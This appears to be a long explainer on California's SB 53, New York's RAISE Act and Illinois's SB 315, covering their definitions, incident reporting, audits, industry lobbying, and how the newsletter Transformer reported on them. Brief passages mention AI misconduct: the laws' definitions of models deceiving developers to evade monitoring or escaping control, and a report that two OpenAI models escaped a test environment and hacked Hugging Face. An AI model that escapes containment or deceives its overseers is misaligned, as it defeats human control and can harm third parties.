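# Shakeel Hashim and Transformer on SB 53, the RAISE Act and later state AI bills

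## Transformer and the state laws it followed

Shakeel Hashim is a London-based journalist who edits Transformer, a newsletter and news site on the politics of artificial intelligence (AI). Transformer has followed US states' efforts to regulate the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Three of those efforts have become law: California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois's SB 315. All three require large AI companies to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, follow what they publish, and report serious incidents to the state. Illinois will also require the companies to pay outsiders to check their compliance.

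### Who writes Transformer and who pays for it

Hashim was a journalist and editor at the Economist, Protocol and Finimize, according to Transformer's staff page. He was also head of communications at the Center for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit central to a movement that has long worried about AI risk. Transformer grew out of a private weekly summary that he sent to hundreds of people working on AI. When he opened it to everyone, his launch post described it as a weekly briefing for policymakers with a focus on AI safety. About a year later, in September 2025, Hashim announced that Transformer was growing from a mostly one-person newsletter into a newsroom with several reporters and editors.

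The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, where Hashim is on the leadership team, publishes Transformer. Most of the funding comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Under Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025), funders have no part in choosing or reviewing stories, and reporters disclose the relationship when they write about a funder. Transformer takes no advertising. Its editors say there is a real chance that AI will soon reshape society and that it could bring equally large risks, though they say they are deeply uncertain how likely that is.

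Opinion pieces by outside authors run in a separate section edited by Jamie Condliffe, and Transformer discloses the affiliation of any author who represents a company. Before publishing criticism of a person or company, news reporters must put the claims to them and reflect the reply fairly. But Transformer also encourages its staff to share their own views, and its news reports contain plenty of judgment. In the news report *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* (2025), Celia Ford stated in her own voice that California's governor had "buckled under industry pressure" the year before. That is her reading, and the article does not attribute it to Hashim. Hashim's byline appears on Transformer's *Weekly Briefing*, including the issue of 13 June 2025, which covered the passage of the RAISE Act.

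### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Ford was describing the veto of SB 1047, a California bill that went well beyond anything now in force. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it to cover models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, recounts that developers would have had to prepare a way to shut the whole system down before training began, assess each model for critical harms before release, hold back any that posed an unreasonable risk, and hire outside auditors. A developer whose model caused death or property damage could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30% for a repeat. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost regardless of where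 people used them, so that a small but dangerous model would escape while a large one faced strict standards for "even the most basic functions". He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules with a firmer basis in evidence, so he commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Their June 2025 report covered transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Ford found it ironic that the recommendations mostly mirrored what Newsom had vetoed, with the notable exception of legal liability. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that Wiener amended SB 53 the next month to incorporate the group's findings.

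### The terms the laws use

The three statutes share most of their definitions, often word for word. A *frontier model* is a general AI model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

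*Catastrophic risk* is defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaped the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes job losses and a chatbot's part in one teenager's suicide. Ford pointed out that these are the things most Americans worry about.

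A *safety framework* (the statutes call it a "frontier AI framework") is a company's published account of how it tests for and limits catastrophic risks. A *safety incident report* is a notice to the state that a specified dangerous event has occurred. The list of such events is short:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and death or injury results;
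- a catastrophic risk comes to pass and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior.

Only the deception case requires a report before anyone has come to harm.

All three are *transparency laws*, which make developers disclose safety plans, test results and incidents without setting the level of safety a model must reach. The Assembly committee described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach" that prescribes no particular standard. The stricter requirement is that a large developer must comply with its own framework. Breaking it is an offense in itself, and the state can fine the company for it. The company may rewrite its framework, so long as it publishes any material change with a justification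 within 30 days. A *third-party audit* here is a check by an outside body on whether the company has followed its framework.

### How the three bills became law

The California Senate gave SB 53 its final approval on 13 September 2025, by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September. His statement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented the law as a response to the working group's report and as a model for the rest of the country. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026, the start date given in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

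New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but she did not intend that text to take effect. In her signing memorandum, she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced a deal with the legislature to change them, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. New Yorkers call the law that carries out such a deal a *chapter amendment*. This one repealed the main article of the RAISE Act and replaced it with one much closer to California's law. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by lawyers at the firm Wiley. Coverage of RAISE from 2025 therefore describes different rules. For instance, the maximum fines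 fell by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 21 May 2026, and the General Assembly adopted it on 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Illinois became the third state with such a law, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) observed in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, and the first to require annual audits. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later.

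### The laws as enacted

The table is based on the enacted texts of three state laws. The California text comes from *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. The New York text is the final amended version of the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois text is the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

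| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | All frontier developers; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same, but only for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California |
| What large developers must publish | Safety framework; a report on each new model with summaries of risk assessments | Same, with a framework that describes practices "in detail" | Same, with framework from 1 January 2028; also an audit summary and redacted audit report |
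| What smaller frontier developers must publish | A basic report on each new model | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred; 24 hours if the risk is imminent | 72 hours from having reason to believe that one occurred; 24 hours if the risk is imminent |
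| Third-party audit | None required | None required | Every year from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum fine for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for that fine | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

Transformer's October 2025 article *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* described SB 53 as applying to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. On 9 October Transformer clarified that most of SB 53 applies to those companies, but other parts also apply to companies below that threshold. The statute does impose duties on smaller frontier developers. They must report safety incidents and publish a basic report with each new model, including details such as its release date,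 intended uses and restrictions. They must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities.

The correction has limited practical effect because the fines in SB 53 apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up that used investors' money to train a huge model and then hid an incident would break the law, but the Attorney General could not seek these fines. New York and Illinois copied this arrangement. Safety employees in California can, however, sue over retaliation themselves, and a judge may award them legal fees. Illinois also bans retaliation, but New York's act has no whistleblower section.

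Much of what companies disclose under these laws will never reach the public. Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, a new office within the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the emergency management agency and Attorney General in Illinois. All three laws exempt the reports from public-records requests. The public gets an annual summary with the names removed, due from January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months, and those stay confidential too. Companies may black out trade secrets and security details in the documents they publish, provided they describe what kind of material they removed and why.

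New York's new office can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. New York and Illinois will also require each large developer to file a statement naming its major owners and to pay a share of the scheme's running costs. The state agency can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day the statement is missing, after a hearing.

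None of the three acts contains a *liability shield*, a rule that protects a developer from being sued for certain harms if it meets stated conditions. Each leaves duties under other laws unchanged. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, which is called *federal preemption*.

The enacted RAISE Act does not require an independent audit, although Capitol News Illinois reported that New York requires one when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. New York and California only require a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess risk. In Illinois, the auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial stake in the company, and the company cannot tie payment to the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has "substantially complied" with the sections of the act on frameworks and model reports,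 and on the strength of its internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit does not cover the separate section on incident reporting, and the auditor need not judge whether the framework is adequate.

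## What AI companies and industry groups wanted

The loudest opponents of SB 53 and the RAISE Act were investors and trade associations. The companies that train frontier models disagreed. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked California to accept federal or European commitments in place of its own rules. OpenAI later backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from lawsuits over catastrophes. A month after that support was reported, it disavowed the liability shield and endorsed SB 315, which is stricter than SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

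### The case against the bills

Trade groups publicly opposed RAISE. The Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and seven other signatories sent New York's legislative leaders a joint letter, R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). They argued that AI companies improve their products by releasing and revising them quickly, and that reviews before each release would slow this down. They said the annual audits then in the bill would burden new companies most. They also objected to holding developers responsible for harm done by other people, which they compared to blaming a carmaker for every accident. Finally, they asked why the bill exempted Empire AI, a state project for university research, if the models were so dangerous.

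The comparison with carmakers does not fit the version that passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *S. 6953--B*. That bill counted another person's misuse of a model against the developer only if the misuse was a foreseeable and probable consequence of the developer's activities and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented it.

NetChoice also considered the bill too vague to obey. Hedger (2025), in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, told Governor Hochul that no company could know in advance what "unreasonable risk" or "reasonable protections" meant. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society agreed in an interview with Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general read the word "reasonable", though many laws share that problem. Hedger also argued that making companies describe how they reduce potential harms compels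 speech, which the First Amendment restricts. He relied on a 2024 ruling that NetChoice won in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court whose decisions bind federal courts in California but not in New York.

The campaign against SB 53 was quieter. Ford reported in Transformer that lobbyists made their case mostly in Senator Wiener's office, arguing that the bill would create needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and add to a patchwork of state laws. She was unimpressed, and wrote that the bill required a handful of very powerful companies to publish documents that most of them already shared, if inconsistently. The trade-secret complaint is also weak against the final law, which lets companies redact trade secrets. By then legislators had raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million and removed a plan for independent audits from 2030. According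 to a California State Assembly analysis, they narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

Despite those concessions, two trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), still asked Newsom for a veto, according to *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025). Some of the AI companies belong to these groups, yet Meta called the signed law "a positive step". Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), credited SB 53 with "thoughtful provisions" for start-ups but said the state should not regulate how companies develop the technology.

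When Illinois took up audits again in 2026, NetChoice (2026) testified that nobody had yet written standards for auditing frontier-model safety or certified anyone to do it, and that companies would face fines of up to $3 million for failing to meet an impossible requirement.

### Did the bills reach start-ups?

Opponents brought up start-ups more often than anything else. Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress called RAISE "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups". About a month earlier, the Chamber had signed the joint letter, which gave the number as just over 2,000. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) replied in *RTFB* that none of the 9,000 would have to do anything. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* (June 2025) also contrasted the eviction claim with the bill's threshold.

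The claim is wrong in that form because of the threshold. Under the bill that passed, a large developer was a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A company that builds an app on someone else's model would have fallen far below that threshold.

The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, responded in *Protect New York's Tech Economy* that the $100 million builds up over a company's whole life, and concluded that "every startup will eventually be covered". The total was cumulative, but it included only spending on computing to train frontier models, so salaries and work on smaller models would not have counted. The group also warned that the bill covered distilled models (smaller models trained on a larger one or its output) costing as little as $5 million.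 But a company making such models would still have been exempt until its total passed $100 million, or about twenty models at $5 million each.

Some start-ups do spend that much. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's company, which is thought to do large training runs but has no revenue. RAISE as passed would probably have covered it, so Mowshowitz's "zero" holds for ordinary start-ups but not for every company that calls itself a start-up. The final version of RAISE replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster notes, which exempts such a company from the heavier duties. After the signing, the American Innovators Network thanked Hochul in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* for recognizing the "unique needs of Little Tech" and, of its earlier complaints, repeated only the one about a patchwork.

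Start-ups below a threshold could still be affected indirectly, because many build on open models, whose weights anyone can download. The AI Alliance, an association that promotes open-source AI, predicted that RAISE would amount to a ban on releasing large open models in New York, and that start-ups would then lose the models they build on. The CCIA made a similar point, that developers have no control over what others do with their models. The worry was reasonable for the bill as passed, which prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, because a developer cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it. But it was a forecast about how large companies would react, and the final act contains no such prohibition.

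### The money spent against RAISE and its sponsor

In October 2025, Transformer reported that state records showed the American Innovators Network had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms that year. One firm, J Strategies, offered "hyperlocal activation services", including online petitions and recruiting people to "champion responsible AI". The group had also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against RAISE and other New York bills since the start of June. Almost $60,000 of that went on Google ads about RAISE, which appeared more than 6 million times. Facebook ads cost between $57,000 and almost $70,000 and appeared about 2 million times. Some supplied a form letter to send to the governor.

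The contract figure is the value of the agreements, not money already paid, and some of the spending concerned other bills. Transformer allowed for this in its estimate that the group's total effort against AI regulation in the state was worth "at least $300,000". The group did not reply to Transformer's questions. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored RAISE in the Senate, said he had not seen such intense lobbying since social media companies fought his bill to protect children online.

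Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor and a former employee of the data company Palantir, told Transformer that he had shown the leading AI companies one draft about a year earlier and another that December. He said some gave "very substantive engagement", while others, meaning Californian venture capital groups, offered no real edits and were later among the loudest of those spending money to kill the bill. He said these groups "just want to carpet bomb the legislative process with money".

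Bores was also running for Congress, which drew a second campaign against him, from the super PAC Leading the Future. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Leading the Future's backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president, and it planned to spend over $100 million on the 2026 midterms, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. It made Bores its first target in November 2025. In a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, its leaders called RAISE a clear example of the "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win the race for AI leadership. Bores replied, according to Common Dreams, that if they were afraid of being regulated by people who understood their business, "they are telling on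 themselves".

The first advertisements ran in Bores's district in December, while Hochul was deciding what to do with the bill. They said RAISE would "fail to keep people safe" and "crush jobs", according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). A later ad from an affiliate did not mention AI safety and instead accused him of profiting from Palantir's work for the immigration authorities. His campaign called the accusation "false and defamatory" in a letter that City & State reported.

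Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored RAISE. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and the attacks made him nationally known. The result is poor evidence that voters punished him for the bill. By late June, super PACs favoring AI safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the year's elections, against $22 million from groups on the industry's side, such as Leading the Future, according to Transformer figures cited by Fortune (2026).

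### Anthropic

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, five days before the bill's final vote. Anthropic (2025) preferred a federal law but said that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It liked that the bill relied on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. It acknowledged that it and other leading developers already did most of what the bill required. It still wanted a law requiring all of them to keep this up, because it thought competition would otherwise tempt companies to cut back on safety work and disclosure as models grew more powerful.

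Anthropic also thought SB 53 should go further. It warned that a threshold based on computing power could miss some powerful models, and asked for more detail about companies' tests and for regulators to have the power to update the rules. New York's final act partly meets the last two requests.

Three months earlier, Anthropic had been much less supportive of RAISE. Transformer reported at the time that its co-founder Jack Clark found some key definitions too broad or unclear and said the bill "represents a real risk to smaller companies". So one of the objections made on behalf of start-ups came from a company that wanted regulation. Anthropic's positions on the two bills are compatible, because RAISE as passed could stop a company from releasing a model and used a spending threshold, whereas SB 53 mainly required disclosure and reserved its heavier duties for companies with large revenues.

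In Illinois, Anthropic opposed the liability shield that OpenAI supported. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state governments, told Munis (2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*) that the bill was a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which would have required frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish and follow a plan for public safety and child protection (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3261*, 2026). That bill was the starting point for SB 315, which Anthropic later supported too. Fernandez said SB 315 set "a new standard", according to the privacy association IAPP.

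### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom on 11 August 2025, while SB 53 was still in the legislature. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or made a "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced it would sign the European code and had committed to testing by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lehane argued that such bodies can run tests a state cannot, including some that need access to secret information, and that inconsistent state rules would burden American companies while Chinese ones ignored them. He also wanted small companies exempted.

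Ford wrote in Transformer that OpenAI wanted a "free pass" to ignore California's rules by meeting looser ones elsewhere. That description is blunt but fair. The European code requires safety frameworks but does not require companies to publish them in full, and under Lehane's proposal, a federal testing agreement alone would have been enough. Companies could have ended up publishing much less.

Miles Brundage, who once ran policy research at OpenAI, doubted the company's motives. In a post that Ford quoted, he called it "very disingenuous" for OpenAI to present itself as keen on federal leadership when it had never set out principles for a federal law. He suspected that OpenAI really wanted to "make the number of bills go down". His complaint was hard to answer in August 2025, though OpenAI was later more specific about what it wanted from Congress.

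### The Illinois liability shield

The same idea reappeared in Illinois six months later, with immunity from lawsuits attached. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February 2026 and described it as "an initiative of OpenAI". The bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, defined a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would not be liable for such a harm if it:

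- had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly;
- had published a safety protocol and followed it up to the model's release;
- had published a report on the model that summarized its risk assessments.

A developer could skip both publications if it expected the new model not to differ materially in capability or risk from one it had already evaluated. A company with its own safety protocol could also qualify by accepting the European requirements or signing a federal testing agreement, much as Lehane had proposed to Newsom.

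The shield would have blocked negligence claims, so victims of a company that had been careless but not reckless could not have recovered damages from it. Because it applied only to critical harms, it would have protected companies in the worst disasters but not in smaller ones. For example, a developer whose model helped a terrorist injure 99 people with a chemical weapon could still have been sued. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities usually depends only on the harm, not on the defendant's state of mind.

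Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified for Illinois's SB 3444. When this became news in April, a spokesperson said that OpenAI supported "approaches like this" because they reduced serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology, according to PPC Land (2026). By then the bill's sponsor, Cunningham, was backing away, writing that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief from liability. The Senate never voted on it, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records that it went back to the Assignments committee on 22 May.

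### Did OpenAI change its mind?

By that point OpenAI had changed its position. In Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* (May 2026), Hashim published previously unreported testimony, shared with the newsletter, in which Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it helped move states toward common standards, but had been "silent" on the shield, and "some took it as an endorsement". OpenAI also endorsed SB 315, apparently the first time it had supported third-party audits in a state bill.

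Hashim took this as a sign of real change and hoped it would last. He pointed out that OpenAI had also just distanced itself from Leading the Future. He thought the shift was good news whether OpenAI had a new appreciation of the stakes or Lehane was "simply reading the room".

OpenAI's new position is easier to believe than its explanation for the old one. SB 3444 required disclosure only as a condition of getting the shield, so without the shield a company had no reason to meet the disclosure terms. It is hard to see how OpenAI could support the bill and have no view on the shield. In OpenAI's favor, it had already told Politico in April that it wanted penalties for noncompliance like those in California and New York, which SB 3444 lacked.

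Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, has a similar complaint about how OpenAI describes its record in California. In August 2026 the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The month before, two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the law had not required anyone to report it. Calvin welcomed the request, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But he found OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny", given how it had behaved at the time. The Next Web reports that OpenAI did not support the bill until Newsom had signed it.

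Hashim's reading has held up better than OpenAI's account of its past. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) listed independent audits among the essential parts of a frontier safety law. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), published in September, called for mandatory national safety rules. OpenAI still wants uniform rules, and in July Lehane was still warning states against "policy creep" beyond the core elements, but the company now accepts much stricter rules as the common standard.

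Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, shifted later still. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* (May 2026) reported that it declared support for SB 315 only after the bill had passed. Pritzker had already said he would sign the bill, so the group gave up nothing by endorsing it. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz also backs, had opposed the bill.

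## Whether disclosure is enough without outside checks

California legislators dropped independent audits from SB 53 in the summer of 2025, less than a year before OpenAI accepted them in Illinois. Without audits, the law mainly requires companies to publish safety plans and holds them to what they publish. Transformer covered the bill sympathetically but was blunt about how hard it would be to catch a company breaking the law.

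### What SB 53 adds to a voluntary promise

Before SB 53, companies' safety policies were voluntary, and Ford wrote in Transformer that some companies seemed to ignore theirs. SB 53 would make them follow their policies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* points out that much of the law requires practices that big companies already claim to follow. Companies that do follow them therefore have little new to do, and others can no longer gain an advantage by skipping them.

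How much this achieves depends on what developers promise. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that SB 53 only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A framework that promises little is therefore legal, and making promises enforceable gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

Ford also argued that SB 53 could help people who sue AI companies. Unlike SB 1047, it does not make developers liable for catastrophes. But anyone suing for negligence has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and published safety policies would help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable. A plaintiff could show that the company skipped a test that all its rivals ran, or that it broke its own rule.

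This is a benefit, but the same record could help defendants, because a weak policy starts to look normal if every company publishes one. The argument also depends on someone suffering harm and then proving that carelessness caused it.

### What legislators cut

Ford's main criticism was that, with the audits gone, the bill relied more on trust than on verification. Catching a violation would depend "almost entirely on someone inside choosing to speak up". Transformer's weekly issue *SB 53 might actually pass* repeated the point and said the bill fell "well short of what many think is needed". After the bill became law, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation reached a similar conclusion in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), which said that enforcement would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.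 It also quoted Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

Dropping the audits and raising the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million were only two of many cuts. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, whose analysis covers the text of 5 September 2025, legislators had also:

- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
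- narrowed some categories of safety incident to those that actually cause harm;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- let companies send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, instead of publishing their assessments;
- taken away the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers;
- exempted false statements about risk that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

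Ford's article, from the first days of September, reflected the higher revenue threshold and the removal of the audits. But she still wrote that the bill would protect independent contractors and other outside collaborators, and the 5 September text had removed the protection for contractors. That change strengthens her criticism, because fewer people can safely report a violation.

The new protections also cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) also traces this limit to late amendments. An engineer on another team who found a hidden problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects any employee who reasonably believes they are reporting a violation of the law, so it should cover a report that the company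 broke its own framework, but it is less help to someone reporting a danger that involves no violation.

### Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act

In December 2025, New York Governor Hochul proposed weakening the RAISE Act to match California's SB 53. The freelance journalist Issie Lapowsky broke the story in Transformer with *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, which cited two anonymous sources who had seen Hochul's edits. They said she wanted to replace the whole text with SB 53's wording, with minimal changes. One source complained that a law "always meant to be a floor" would become the ceiling.

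Her proposal would have removed four main parts of the bill:

- **The release ban.** RAISE prohibited companies from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under Hochul's text, a company could release a model that had failed its safety tests.
- **The spending test.** Hochul substituted California's revenue threshold for the $100 million in computing costs.
- **The distillation rule.** RAISE covered some distilled models, so that it would reach companies such as China's DeepSeek. "They just let China off the hook," one source said.
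- **The higher fines.** RAISE allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul proposed a cap of $1 million.

Lapowsky also reported that RAISE required companies to report an incident once they had "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of harm, whereas the replacement would require a report only after harm had occurred. That is nearly right, but SB 53's deception category does not require harm.

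Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, would not discuss the details. One source guessed the super PAC's ad against Bores had scared the governor, although Bores had recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for her campaign. Devoe replied that donations "have no impact on government decisions" and that Hochul judges every bill on its merits. The sources also said Hochul had gone further than the local industry group Tech:NYC, which preferred some of RAISE's language to SB 53's.

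The final law kept little of what she had proposed to cut. It dropped the release ban, the spending test and the distillation rule, and it capped fines for repeat violations at $3 million, a tenth of the original figure. New York did keep a few terms stricter than California's, such as a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and an office that can write rules.

One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing Hochul's version and vetoing the bill, since California already imposed the same duties on the same companies. That judgment would be too harsh for the final law, which lets a second attorney general enforce those duties as well as the stricter terms above. Carnegie Endowment (2026) considered the overlap a strength because New York had matched existing rules instead of adding to a patchwork. Matching those rules does simplify compliance, but New York gave up the release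 ban to do so.

*The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, a Transformer opinion piece by a sponsor of the original bill, had argued for keeping enforceable minimums. It compared RAISE to New York's data-security law, which requires companies to take reasonable measures to protect consumers' data and lets the Attorney General sue those that don't. The comparison shows that a state can enforce a "reasonable" standard without specifying every technical measure. It is less useful for judging how well such a standard would prevent AI catastrophes, because data breaches, unlike AI catastrophes, are common enough for regulators to learn from past cases.

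### A failed safety test under three laws

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue tests a new model and finds that it can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The company's safeguards do not reliably stop the model from doing this.

Under RAISE as the legislature passed it, the company could not have released the model while the risk remained unreasonable, and doing so could have brought a fine of up to $10 million. The state might still not have heard about the test, because a bad result in a planned test is not obviously a safety incident.

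Under SB 53, the answer depends on the company's own framework. If the framework rules out releasing such a model, releasing it breaks the law and could cost up to $1 million, or 0.05% of the company's annual revenue. If the framework leaves the decision to executives, they may release the model, but they must publish a summary of the risk assessment and its results by the day of release. They may black out sensitive details. The company could also loosen its framework first, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It would not have to file an incident report, because nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived anyone. If the company decided to use the model only internally, the state would receive a confidential summary of the risk, but the public would not be told about it.

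SB 315 leaves the company with the same choice, but from 2028 an auditor would examine whether the company had followed its framework and could read the unredacted test results. The auditor should discover the violation if the framework ruled out the release, though perhaps months after the model came out, but would have no violation to find if the framework permitted it.

Suppose the same test result comes from a lab that has spent $300 million on computing to train a frontier model but has no revenue. RAISE as passed would have treated the lab as a large developer, so its release ban would have applied. Under all three current laws, the lab is a smaller frontier developer. It must report safety incidents and publish a basic description of the model, but it does not need a safety framework, a published risk assessment or an auditor. It could release the model without mentioning the test,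 provided it made no materially false statement about the risk. Even if it did make one, it would not face the fines that apply to large developers.

The revenue test's one safeguard is that it counts affiliates, so a rich company cannot escape by moving its research into a subsidiary. But the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a lab that starts selling a hit product in January could avoid the heavier duties until the next January. A revenue threshold makes sense when it spares small companies paperwork they cannot afford, but less so here, because a lab that can spend $300 million on computing can afford to write a safety plan.

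### What the Illinois audits can find

The audits in SB 315 directly address Ford's complaint about relying on insiders. The auditor can compare a company's promises with its internal records. That could reveal a skipped test, a missing safeguard, or a published summary that makes the results look better than they were.

The auditor measures a company only against its own framework. A company could set its danger threshold so high that no model would ever reach it, follow its framework and pass every audit, so passing does not establish that a model is safe. An auditor can also find substantial compliance despite some lapses, and the audit does not cover incident reporting. The company chooses and pays the auditor. The fee cannot depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

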